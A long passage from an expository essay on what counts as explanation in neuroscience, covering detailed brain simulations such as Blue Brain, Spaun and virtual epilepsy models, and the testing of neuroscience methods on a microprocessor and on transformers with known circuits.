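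Mechanists and their critics disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver considers even Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the spike a mere "mechanism sketch", because it does not specify the molecular processes that open and close the ion channels. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation, or at least does it no harm. According to the same entry, critics have often misread mechanists as believing that more detail always makes a better explanation.

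Who is right seems to depend on the question. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain much of why a spike rises and falls as it does, but not why a change in voltage opens a channel, which requires molecular detail to explain.

#### Interventions

The philosopher James Woodward counts something as an explanation if it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give the example of Anna, who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law explains why it popped without mentioning molecules, because it shows how the volume depends on the temperature, and Anna could have changed the outcome by changing the temperature. If someone asks instead why gases expand when heated, the law only restates what needs explaining, and the answer has to describe the molecules. Siegel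 and Craver therefore see Woodward's account and the mechanists' account as complementary.

Woodward's account offers simulators their best philosophical support. Each run of a faithful model shows what would happen if something were different, and a simulated intervention can be as precise as anyone likes. But each run covers only one case, whereas the gas law covers every temperature and the formula τ/(1 − w) covers every strength of feedback below 1.

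For the same reason, leaving out detail can make a statement more informative. Strictly speaking, the result of a detailed simulation holds only for the parameter values used in that run, and there may be billions of them. The statement that activity fades in one second when w is 0.98 and τ is 20 milliseconds holds, if true, for every circuit that meets those two conditions.

Some counterfactual questions are about circuits that do not exist. Gao and Ganguli describe a study of the molecular network that controls cell division in yeast, in which researchers found a way to count and sample all the simplified networks that would produce the same cycle. There were astronomically many, but only 3% were more robust than the real one, which suggests that evolution favoured robustness. A perfect copy of the yeast's own network could not have shown this, because the evidence comes from comparing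 that network with the alternatives.

#### Levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. For a cash register, these are addition, the method of adding digits and carrying, and the electronics.

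By this standard, a simulation built up from neurons and synapses covers only the physical level. Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain*, cites the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who similarly thought that simulating a vast circuit in every subcellular detail was unlikely to reveal the underlying computations. Like the Human Brain Project's critics, Colombo thinks researchers need hypotheses to test, in this case about what the circuits compute and by which algorithms. Without them, he argues, the builders of large simulations learn more about their computers than about brains. For instance, they learn how memory, communication between processors and power consumption limit one another.

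Marr's standard is the hardest for a project like Blue Brain to meet, because Blue Brain deliberately built its models without assuming what the tissue computes. But the standard does not suit every question about the brain. A doctor can explain an epileptic seizure as runaway excitation without saying what it is for, since a seizure is not a computation.

#### Skill

The philosopher Henk de Regt treats understanding as something the scientist has. A review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his criterion for an intelligible theory, which is that scientists must be able to recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. Someone who understands the self-exciting population can see at once that the activity will last much longer as w approaches 1, even if they cannot say exactly how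 much longer.

This is close to the standard that Gao and Ganguli took from Feynman, but it depends on who is using the theory. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) argues that whether a theory counts as intelligible varies with context and can change over time. This could give defenders of simulation some support, because a researcher who had run thousands of experiments on a simulated cortex might learn to foresee roughly what it would do, as an experienced sailor can foresee the weather.

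That skill would be useful, but probably not enough for de Regt. Brain Inspired, a podcast on which he has discussed his work, summarises his view as requiring both an explanation based on a theory and the skill to work with that theory. A researcher who guesses correctly but cannot say why meets only part of this requirement. De Regt's criterion also applies to people, not models, so adding detail to a model cannot meet it unless someone learns to use the result.

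### Blue Brain and Spaun

Miłkowski applied the mechanists' account to Blue Brain and found that it had no clear phenomenon to explain. The project modeled a column of rat cortex, but it is uncertain whether a column has any definite function. If not, a column may be no more of a mechanism than an arbitrary length of the digestive tract.

Miłkowski still regarded Blue Brain as an environment in which researchers could build explanatory models once they had chosen a question. One team had already used it to investigate which electrical currents produce the signals that electrodes pick up from large groups of neurons. He also complained that nobody could judge the column model's accuracy, because the project had published no tests of the whole model against its data. The 2015 and 2026 papers largely answered that complaint, but not the one about the missing phenomenon. The journal reviewers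 who asked what the 2026 model did for a rat made much the same point.

Miłkowski compares Blue Brain with Spaun, a model that Chris Eliasmith's laboratory published in 2012. Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons, which are much simpler than Blue Brain's and are organised into parts that correspond to brain areas. It receives images of digits and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying handwriting, recalling lists, counting and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests, and it switches between them without anyone altering the model.

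Spaun's builders wanted to explain the brain's ability to switch flexibly from one task to another. They proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control the switching. Miłkowski therefore counts Spaun as an explanatory model, although it contains much less biological detail than Blue Brain. He notes that Markram said Spaun was not a model of the brain at all.

Eliasmith defends the opposite approach to Markram's. He argues that large brain models will bring the expected benefits only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and use methods that let them vary the level of detail. He is wary of projects in which modellers insist on one correct level and expect interesting behaviour to emerge by itself.

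Miłkowski points out that Spaun's builders never defined task switching precisely, which makes it hard to tell whether the model succeeds. For example, people find it difficult to switch away from a strongly activated task. Spaun does not reproduce this difficulty, and it is unclear whether it should. The model also has very little long-term memory and cannot move its eyes. Markram's old objection that a network can perform a function without working as the brain does applies to Spaun too. Miłkowski thinks Spaun could offer at most a highly idealized and plausible explanation.

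### The case for detail

Defenders of detailed models can reasonably answer some of these criticisms by pointing out that biologists often describe a structure before they know what it does. Miłkowski accepts this, and thinks that knowing the structure of the cortex's small circuits will help researchers specify what needs explaining. The anatomist Kathleen Rockland, replying to Douglas and Martin in the discussion that DeFelipe and colleagues published, cites a precedent from chemistry, in which chemists arrived at the principles of the periodic table by first studying the properties of individual elements. She suggests that neuroscience is still at such an early stage that it should perhaps emphasize properties more and principles less. She wants both complete reconstructions of small volumes and selective sampling.

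This argument supports collecting data more than it supports simulating everything at once, because chemists found the pattern by comparing elements. The same is true of Ngai's defence of gathering data without a hypothesis.

Researchers also have a technical reason to build full-size models. Carmin.tv's *Networks of spiking neurons* (2023), the description of a talk on large network models, warns that shrinking a network, or treating it as infinitely large to simplify the mathematics, may distort the correlations in its neurons' activity. A small model can then give a simple but wrong explanation, and researchers might not discover the error without a full-size model to check it against. The description also objects that models reduced to bare equations give other researchers little to build on when they want to explain more.

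The philosopher Michael Strevens's account of explanation gives detailed models a more definite role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one starts with all the causal influences on an event and removes or weakens every statement not needed to derive that the event occurs. The explanation is what remains. If a rock breaks a window, the explanation omits the rock's exact path and the shape of each fragment, because the window would have broken even if these had been different. It would have to include them if the question were why the window broke in exactly that pattern.

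Researchers could attempt something like this procedure on a faithful simulation, though nobody can carry it out on a living brain. They could replace branching neurons with point neurons, give all the synapses of one type the same strength, or average a whole population into a single rate, and check after each change whether the behaviour they were studying survived. For the self-exciting population, they might be able to remove almost everything except w and τ. The detailed model would then be the starting point of the explanation and the means of checking it. They would first have to decide which behaviour to explain, because otherwise they could not tell which details were safe to remove.

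## What experiments on simulated brains have taught

Researchers have now run enough experiments on detailed brain models to judge the models by what those experiments have found. In some, they made changes that are impossible in living tissue, such as cutting only one type of connection between two layers of a simulated rat cortex.

### Simulators as instruments

Einevoll and colleagues defend this way of working by comparing a brain simulator to calculus. Newton developed calculus to work out what shape of orbit his two hypotheses predicted, because nobody could tell just by looking at them. If the predicted orbits had been wrong, he could have changed the hypotheses and kept the mathematics. A simulator likewise takes any candidate model of a network and calculates what experimenters should measure if the model is right. The only hypotheses built into the simulator concern how single neurons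 combine their inputs and fire, and these are well established.

Einevoll and colleagues call brain simulators "mathematical observatories". This comparison partly answers the 2014 complaint that the Human Brain Project's simulations had no hypotheses to test, since a telescope has none either. But astronomers still have to decide where to point a telescope, and Einevoll and colleagues leave the equivalent decision to the simulator's user.

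The comparison with calculus also slightly overstates what a simulator can do. Newton used calculus to derive general results, such as that a planet bound to the Sun by gravity moves in an ellipse whatever its mass, while a simulator works out one case at a time. Still, a single case can be a strong test. In 1951 Hodgkin and Huxley solved their equations on a hand-operated calculating machine, and the result accurately predicted the speed and shape of a spike travelling along the squid's nerve fibre.

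For whole networks, Einevoll and colleagues expect a "biological imitation game", in which candidate models compete to match recordings. They expect a group of similar models that shrinks as experiments accumulate, rather than a single winner. They also admit that nobody has settled what counts as a match. A model might have to reproduce the exact timing of each neuron's spikes or only the average rate of a population. The choice depends partly on which of these one thinks the brain uses to carry information, so even comparing the models requires some theory.

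Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties when they use simulated brains to test their analysis methods. Neuroscientists rely on software to work out which neuron produced which spike, or which areas influence each other. They usually cannot check the results in a living brain, but they can in a simulated one, where the correct answer is known. The simulation need not match any real tissue closely, because a method that is supposed to work in general should work there too. The reasoning behind these tests is sound, though they teach researchers about their methods and not directly about the brain.

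### Cutting one connection

In the textbook account of the cortex, signals from the thalamus arrive in layer 4, pass up to layers 2 and 3, and then go down to layers 5 and 6. Blue Brain's 2026 model reproduced the experiment described earlier in which Varani and colleagues silenced layer 4 with light, which weakened the response in layers 2 and 3.

That result has two possible explanations, because layer 4 cells excite the cells above them directly and also excite inhibitory cells that act on the same targets. The light silenced about 95% of the excitatory cells in layer 4, and some in the lower part of layer 3, so it disrupted both routes.

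Isbister and colleagues used the model to separate the direct effect of layer 4 from its indirect effects. They left the layer 4 cells firing and cut only their direct connections to the excitatory cells above. The response fell by almost the same amount as when they silenced the cells, so in the model the direct route accounts for nearly all the effect. They then cut the other inputs in turn. Layer 5 contributed much less than layer 4, layer 6 contributed almost nothing, and the connections among the cells of layers 2 and 3 mattered about as much as those from layer 4.

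This is an explanation in Woodward's sense, because it identifies which change would make a difference and which would not. But nobody has confirmed it in tissue, and the experiments that best justify having a simulator are also the hardest to check. According to Isbister and colleagues, no available technique can block the connection from layer 4 alone in a living animal, and silencing layer 5 would require mouse strains that did not exist when they wrote. They think that blocking the connections among the cells of layers 2 and 3, without silencing the cells, may only ever be possible in a simulation.

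Confidence in the result depends on the rest of the model, and one feature of the model gives reason for doubt. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (Tharayil, Isbister and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model's thalamic fibres mainly contact layer 5, with further synapses in layers 2 to 4. After a stimulus, spiking in the model starts in layer 6 and spreads upwards, whereas in animals it tends to start in layer 4. If the model gives layer 4 too little input from the thalamus, it may also underestimate how much layer 4 contributes compared with the other layers. This error would affect the ranking of the layers more than the finding that layer 4 acts through its direct connections.

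### Rewiring the inhibitory cells

Isbister and colleagues made a broader change than cutting one connection when they rewired the model to follow the targeting rules seen under the electron microscope. One class of inhibitory cell now placed its synapses on or near the cell bodies of its targets, and another mainly contacted other inhibitory cells. As described earlier, the rewiring strengthened the upper layers' responses to a simulated whisker flick and delayed responses in every layer.

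The researchers can explain some of what happened before the flick. After the rewiring, most excitatory populations outside layer 6 needed about as much outside excitation as before to keep firing at the same rate, even though they had fewer inhibitory synapses and would be expected to need less. Isbister and colleagues conclude that inhibition close to the cell body is more effective, which makes up for the smaller number of synapses. The inhibitory cells, which now inhibited one another more, needed extra excitation from outside.

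Isbister and colleagues explain less about the flick itself. They suggest that precise targeting plays different roles in different layers, which restates the result more than it explains it. They also noticed that two classes of inhibitory cell became strongly inhibited late in the response, just as the excitatory cells of layers 5 and 6 became more active. The excitatory cells may have been released from inhibition, but they leave this question for later studies.

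After moving the synapses, the team recalibrated their strengths so that a single spike would still have the measured effect at the cell body. For the class that targets cell bodies, this meant raising the average number of vesicles ready for release by a factor of 2.4. They also retuned the artificial input. Both steps were reasonable, but they left the two circuits differing in several ways, which makes a more precise answer difficult. Adding the targeting rules one at a time would help show which of them delays the responses. A direct test in tissue isn't possible, because nobody can raise a rat whose inhibitory cells have no targeting preferences.

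### Tracing the sources of an EEG wave

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from outside the tissue, and every recording mixes the currents of a huge number of cells. When someone flicks a rat's whisker, an electrode in the skull picks up a positive wave lasting about 5 milliseconds, called P1, followed by a negative wave of similar length, called N1. Physiologists disagree about what causes these waves. P1 might come directly from thalamic input, but it does not appear until around the 13th day of life, which suggests it depends on connections within the cortex that mature at that age.

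Tharayil and colleagues studied the question with a piece of the Blue Brain model containing about 210,000 neurons. They used an electrical model of a rat's head to calculate how a current at any point on any neuron affects the electrode. Adding up these effects for the cells in one layer shows how much that layer contributes to the wave.

Finding out which cells caused those currents is harder. Deleting a population's connections would change the firing of every cell downstream, so the EEG would change for many reasons at once. Instead, the team ran the simulation normally and recorded every spike. They then ran it again with the network disconnected, activating every synapse except those of the population they were studying at the times recorded in the first run. The difference between the two EEG signals is that population's contribution. As a check, they did this for every population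 and added up the contributions. The sum was close to the original wave, but noisier.

In the model, P1 comes mostly from thalamic fibres that directly excite cells in layers 2, 3 and 5. Connections within the cortex change P1's height by only about 15%. N1 has a more complicated origin, with large contributions from both thalamic input to layer 6 and inhibition within layer 5.

In the rewired version, the N1 wave was larger and 25% narrower than in the original, although the inhibitory cells responsible for most of the difference fired at nearly the same rate in both versions. Their synapses, however, were in different positions. A large cell in layer 5 has a long dendrite that reaches towards the surface of the brain. When inhibitory current crosses the membrane near the cell body, an opposite current crosses it along that dendrite, so the two ends of the cell act like the poles of a small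 battery. An electrode in the skull detects this arrangement much better than the same current spread over the whole cell.

This is the clearest explanation from the three experiments. It specifies which feature matters and the physical reason why, and it applies to any cell of that shape. It also depends on modeling neurons in detail, because a point neuron has no ends.

It is less certain that the model correctly describes the rat. The simulated waves differ from real ones in several respects, including their size, and the more realistic wiring made the height of N1 relative to P1 less realistic, which surprised the researchers. The model also conflicts with the closest thing to a test in tissue. When Bruyns-Haylett and colleagues gave animals a drug that blocks inhibition, P1 and the start of N1 did not change, but N1 lasted longer. In the model, inhibition affects the start of N1, and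 the length of N1 depends mainly on the thalamus. Tharayil and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of results "contrast sharply".

The researchers also give reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The animals were adults, whereas the model represents a young rat, and the drug could have changed the firing of the whole circuit, which their replay method deliberately prevents. Simulating the drug itself in the connected model would be a fairer test, but they leave that to future work. Their finding that the thalamus drives P1 agrees in part with earlier models of primate cortex, but agreement between models is weak evidence when nobody has checked any of them in tissue.

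### What the reviewers wanted to learn

The reviewers of the 2026 model accepted its results but questioned their value. In its final assessment of Isbister and colleagues' paper, the journal called the findings solid but added that a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them. One reviewer pointed out that only one of the figures dealt with the whole model. The same reviewer objected that none of the simulations involved a realistic task, and asked what anyone learns from the work "conceptually".

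Isbister and colleagues replied, as they had to the complaint about tasks, that the model is mainly a resource for later studies. They had not known at first whether the full model would settle into stable activity, and they consider it a major achievement that it did. They also list studies that have already used the model, including some on how synapses change with experience, how activity travels between cortical areas and how spike-sorting software distorts results. The reviewer was largely satisfied and called the model a useful resource, but noted that most of the original limitations remained.

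The reply is reasonable for a paper that introduces a tool. But the studies on the list come from the project's own researchers, so they don't yet show that outsiders will use the model. A reviewer of the companion paper by Reimann and colleagues warned that the model's size, complexity and many specific design decisions might make it unwieldy for anyone else.

At least one finding did need the full model. In some areas the neurons fired largely in step, while in others they fired more independently. Isbister and colleagues traced the difference to the longer-range wiring. A few areas form a strongly interconnected group, and the areas with synchronized activity either belonged to it or were next to a member. Elsewhere, inputs from distant areas were so varied that they did little more than add noise. The team calls this explanation tentative, but it is a general statement about how structure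 shapes activity, the kind of result the reviewer had asked for.

Another result shows that a detailed model can reproduce an effect without explaining it. A second reviewer asked whether the model could reproduce a paradoxical effect seen in real cortex, where stimulating inhibitory cells makes them fire less. When Isbister and colleagues presented the model with high-contrast patterns and stimulated one class of inhibitory cell, the cells of that class in layer 6 became less active. The effect disappeared with a uniform grey input. Mahrach and colleagues had found something similar in a deep layer of the mouse motor cortex, but not in the upper layers. Isbister and colleagues suggest that later studies could use the model to understand the effect better.

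Two equations are enough to show how such a paradox can arise. Let E and I be the changes in the average firing rates of the excitatory and inhibitory cells once activity has settled, and let s be the extra stimulation of the inhibitory cells. As in the self-exciting population described earlier, w is the strength with which the excitatory cells excite one another. Suppose that

E = wE − I

I = 2E + s

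The first equation rearranges to I = (w − 1)E. If w is 0.5, solving the two equations gives E = −0.4s and I = 0.2s, so the stimulated cells fire more and the excitatory cells fire less, as one would expect. If w is 1.5, the solution is E = −0.67s and I = −0.33s, so both groups fire less.

The difference is whether w is greater than 1. Above that value, the activity of the excitatory cells would keep growing if inhibition did not stabilize it. Extra stimulation of the inhibitory cells then reduces excitatory activity so much that the inhibitory cells lose more input than they gained.

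This may or may not be what happens in layer 6 of the Blue Brain model. If the neurons respond more strongly to one another when they are already active, that would raise w, which would fit the fact that the effect appears only with high contrast. But the researchers stimulated inhibitory cells in every layer, so those in layer 6 may have lost excitation from other layers. The detailed model could separate the two explanations, but only because a simpler model suggests which experiment to run, which is to stimulate the inhibitory cells of layer 6 alone. If their firing still fell, the explanation based on w would remain possible, and if it did not, the lost input from other layers would be the more likely cause.

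### Models without neurons

The simulations that have come closest to helping patients do not model individual neurons. About a third of people with epilepsy do not respond to drugs, and some of them have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures begin. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, around 40% of those who have surgery continue to have seizures, a figure that has barely improved in 50 years. The surgery often fails because surgeons have not correctly identified the tissue responsible.

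The Virtual Epileptic Patient, developed by Viktor Jirsa's group in Marseille, is a coarse-grained model that researchers fit to one person's brain. The review *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how they build it. They divide the brain into regions using a magnetic resonance scan and estimate the connections between regions from a second scan that traces bundles of fibres. They model each region with the same small set of equations, called the Epileptor, which can switch between normal activity and a seizure. A statistical procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model reproduces seizures recorded through electrodes in the patient's brain. The fitted values show how prone each region is to starting a seizure. Researchers can also remove regions from the model and see whether the seizures stop.

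In *Delineating epileptogenic networks using brain imaging data and personalized modeling*, Jirsa's group tested the method on the records of 53 patients. Doctors had also identified about 60% of the regions that the model identified. This figure is hard to interpret because the doctors may have been wrong too. For this reason, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, built 30 simulated patients on which researchers can test such methods against a known answer. Those tests show whether a method works when the model's assumptions hold, but not whether those assumptions hold in people.

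The 25 patients who had surgery provide better evidence. In patients whose seizures stopped, surgeons had left an average of 2.8% of the regions that the model identified, compared with 40.7% in patients whose seizures continued. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, the regions left behind may well have still been causing seizures. This difference is what one would expect if the model were right, but the sample is small. Patients with more widespread disease may also have both more regions that surgeons cannot remove and a worse chance of recovery, whether or not the model is right.

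A randomized trial should settle whether the method helps. Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing ceremony of RHU EPINOV project* (2023) describes a study of 356 patients at 12 French centres, in which doctors plan surgery with a virtual brain for one group and without it for the other. The main comparison is how often patients in each group have seizures a year after the operation. At a meeting in December 2025, the researchers presented preliminary results and two individual cases, in one of which the model indicated that removing less tissue could have stopped the seizures. EBRAINS expected the evaluation to finish in late 2026, with the analysis to follow, so it is too early to say whether virtual brains improve surgery.

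If the trial succeeds, it will be a better test of a brain model than any applied to Blue Brain's simulated cortex. The question is specific, the model produces a recommendation for each patient, and the outcome does not depend on how the researchers tuned the model. A surgeon mainly needs to know where seizures start and how they spread, and a model with a few parameters per brain region may be enough to show that.

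The same model would be useless for many other questions. It cannot predict the effect of a drug on an ion channel, because it has no ion channels. It can identify a region as prone to seizures but cannot show whether the cause is a loss of inhibitory cells, a change in synapses or something else, because one fitted number represents all of these. It also could not have shown why moving inhibitory synapses closer to the cell body changes an EEG wave.

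More detail is therefore worth including when it changes the answer to the question being asked, which researchers can check by removing it, as described earlier. The EEG result depends on the shape of the neurons. The layer 4 finding clearly depends on separate layers and types of connection, but it may not depend on branching dendrites or realistic ion channels. Repeating that experiment with point neurons would show whether it does. Einevoll and colleagues want simulators at several levels of detail, with the simpler models derived from the more complex ones where possible, which would make such comparisons easier.

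## Testing the methods on systems that are already understood

Isbister and colleagues concluded that layer 4 acts on the layers above it mainly through direct connections, but nobody could check whether they were right, because nobody knows the full explanation of what the cortex does. Most explanations drawn from brains, or from detailed simulations of them, have this weakness, so an analysis may have found the real mechanism or only a plausible one.

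Because a machine's design is documented, researchers can study the machine using only the methods they would use on a living thing, then check their conclusions against the design. This also tests the weakest premise in the case for brain simulation, which is that people can explain anything they can inspect and change at will.

### The biologist and the radio

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), a humorous essay by a cell biologist, made the idea well known. Lazebnik was worried about research on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. His field published about 10,000 papers a year, yet its models kept failing. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test any method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

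"Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?" imagines biologists trying to work out how a radio works. They would buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and see what stopped working. One laboratory would find that the music stops without a long extendable object, and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find that some radios need a graphite part instead. The two would argue until somebody found the switch that determines which part the radio needs.

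All these findings would be true, and they would be enough to repair a radio with a visibly burnt part. They would not help with a radio that had several parts out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer could repair the second radio because circuit diagrams are a standard, quantitative language that lets engineers calculate what each change would do. Biologists' diagrams, which use arrows to join the proteins they study, seldom allow such calculations.

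*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) applies the same joke to neuroscience. Its imaginary researchers measure the heat from a computer's parts and find that the processor is active in almost every task. By comparing 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, they learn to diagnose the fault, which would be useful, but they still don't know how a disk controller works.

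Lazebnik's and Brown's scientists were imaginary, so the two writers could decide what they would find. Three years after Brown's article, two researchers published a real version of the experiment.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An almost identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. They then used this wiring diagram to write a simulator that calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

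The simulated chip matches the real one in its parts, wiring, activity and function, since it runs the original games. Jonas and Kording therefore had the kind of access that researchers who simulate brains hope for. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games.

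Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead anyone to this description.

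They began with the wiring, using an algorithm that identifies cell types from their connections. It sorted the transistors in one region of the chip into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups partly reflected what the transistors do, such as storing a value, but did not show how the chip computes.

Next they fixed each transistor in the "on" state, one at a time, and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first image. All three games failed when any one of 1,560 transistors was disabled, two failed for each of another 200, and only one failed for each of another 186. Disabling any of the rest, about 45% of the transistors, made no difference. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that some cells were specific to *Donkey Kong*. But the transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which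 any program may use, and the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some feature of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. The five they show as examples have no direct role in setting brightness, and their apparent preference probably came from differences between stages of the game.

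The researchers compared 64 transistors and found very weak correlations between most pairs. But the number that switched together differed greatly from what independent transistors would produce. Other scientists had found the same combination in real neurons and taken it as a clue to how neurons interact.

A one-bit adder shows how easily such measures can miss a simple rule. Leaving aside the carry, its output is 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1:

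| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four combinations of a and b are equally common, the output is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so it does not correlate with a. The same holds for b, and a and b do not correlate with each other. But any two of the three values determine the third. A researcher who looks at one signal or one pair at a time will therefore find no relationship, but can find the rule in four trials by setting both inputs.

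Coarser measurements gave a mixture of true and false results. The average activity of whole regions had rhythms that looked much like brain waves, but on the chip these are by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used Granger causality, a test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The correct links could be told from the wrong ones only because the chip's design was known.

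The most successful method was dimension reduction, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few time courses. Jonas and Kording reduced it to six and compared these with 25 internal signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the clock that sets the chip's pace, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the design, though knowing that a chip has a clock does little to explain how it adds. The researchers could also identify these features only because they had the list of 25 signals, and they chose to use six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable results.

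In each case the methods found structure in the activity but did not identify the modules that produce it or what their signals represent. A weakness of the study is that Jonas and Kording judged the results by eye against their own idea of a satisfying explanation rather than scoring them. They also describe their use of the methods as naïve. Their experiment is good evidence that these methods are not enough to explain a system, even with perfect access to it, but it leaves open whether other methods would do better.

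### Was it a fair test?

Jonas and Kording accept that a processor is not much like a brain. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel, have far more inputs than transistors, and evolved rather than being engineered. But the researchers argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of component, no randomness, fewer modules and a clearer layout.

This reply works less well for the experiments in which they disabled transistors. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster compares these experiments with a study in which Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in larval zebrafish. The fish usually kept swimming, but either more or less vigorously than before, and sometimes the change was the opposite of what the researchers expected. A damaged chip tends either to run or to crash. Damaging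 a brain may therefore reveal more than damaging a chip, although Benster agrees that damaging every part in turn would not show how either system works.

The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) raises a more radical doubt about the large brain projects by asking whether the brain is a computer at all. Even if the brain is not a computer, the chip is still a warning about the methods, because a part can respond strongly to brightness without having anything to do with it.

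The choice of behaviours is a more serious problem. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so when a game fails to start, it is hard to tell which function was lost. Jonas and Kording concede that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as an addition. They add that neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because even a simple task requires an animal to use attention, perception and movement together.

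Benster also thinks better experiments could have succeeded. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor to learn what it does, then on a handful to discover the logic gates, and then on a small circuit such as an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these findings would give the description that engineers use. This would work because, as the table above shows, controlling the inputs reveals a rule that passive recording misses. But the researcher has to know where an adder begins and ends, and Benster points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of this kind.

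Jonas and Kording largely agree. They think they could have searched for adders if they had known from theory that processors contain them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches.

### Later attempts

No one appears to have recovered the 6502's design with neuroscience's methods since then, but researchers have improved some of those methods. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examines the problem with disabling one part at a time. It uses a small artificial network that had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

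Removing one particular neuron with all its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Presumably a malfunctioning neuron does more harm than a missing one. Removing neurons one at a time had therefore made an important neuron look useless, which shows that the problem with this method is not limited to digital chips.

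Fakhar and Hilgetag addressed this problem by disabling many combinations of parts and calculating each part's Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the parts. If either of two parts is enough for a system to work, removing one alone changes nothing, so each seems unnecessary. But when one adds the parts in turn, the first makes the system work and the second contributes nothing. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed useless was the most important in the network.

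The values only rank the parts, so the researchers had to study the neuron's mechanism separately to learn what it did. They traced the most important contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibited themselves and each other. The method also scales badly because a large system has too many combinations to try.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* replies to the microprocessor study with an example from a real circuit, the fewer than a hundred neurons that track which way a fruit fly's head is pointing. The researcher worked out the effective layout of the wiring, then searched for synaptic strengths that would make it a ring attractor, a network in which a patch of activity can move around a ring and stay at any position. The resulting network behaved like the biological circuit. The method succeeded, but the circuit was small and had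 only one function, and the researcher had a definite mechanism to aim for.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Artificial neural networks resemble brains more closely than a processor does. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) recommends testing neuroscience's methods on these networks because their units combine many inputs and learn from experience, while researchers can still observe and change everything in them. Such tests have already cast doubt on tuning curves. In several studies, units with strong preferences mattered less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and networks with more of these units sometimes performed worse.

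Lindsay prefers to test methods on networks whose workings nobody knows. Researchers who know the answer may steer a method towards it without noticing, and tidy test cases favour methods that find tidy mechanisms. Lindsay would judge an explanation by whether it correctly predicts the results of new experiments. But nobody can then tell how much of a network's workings a method has found. For this reason, interpretability researchers, who try to explain trained networks, have built networks that contain a known algorithm.

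Most of these are transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. The components responsible for one behaviour are called a circuit.

In *Tracr* (2023), David Lindner and colleagues present a compiler that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for the letters c, x, a it gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. In the compiled transformer, an MLP marks each x and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. Anyone who analyses the transformer can check their explanation against the program.

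Compiled weights look quite unlike trained ones, so a method might succeed on them and fail on trained networks. In *InterpBench* (2024), Rohan Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second network to follow the compiled one. During training, they take a component's value on one input and insert it into a run on another. They adjust the weights until the output changes as it would in the program, and penalise any effect from components outside the circuit. The trained network then has realistic weights and a known circuit.

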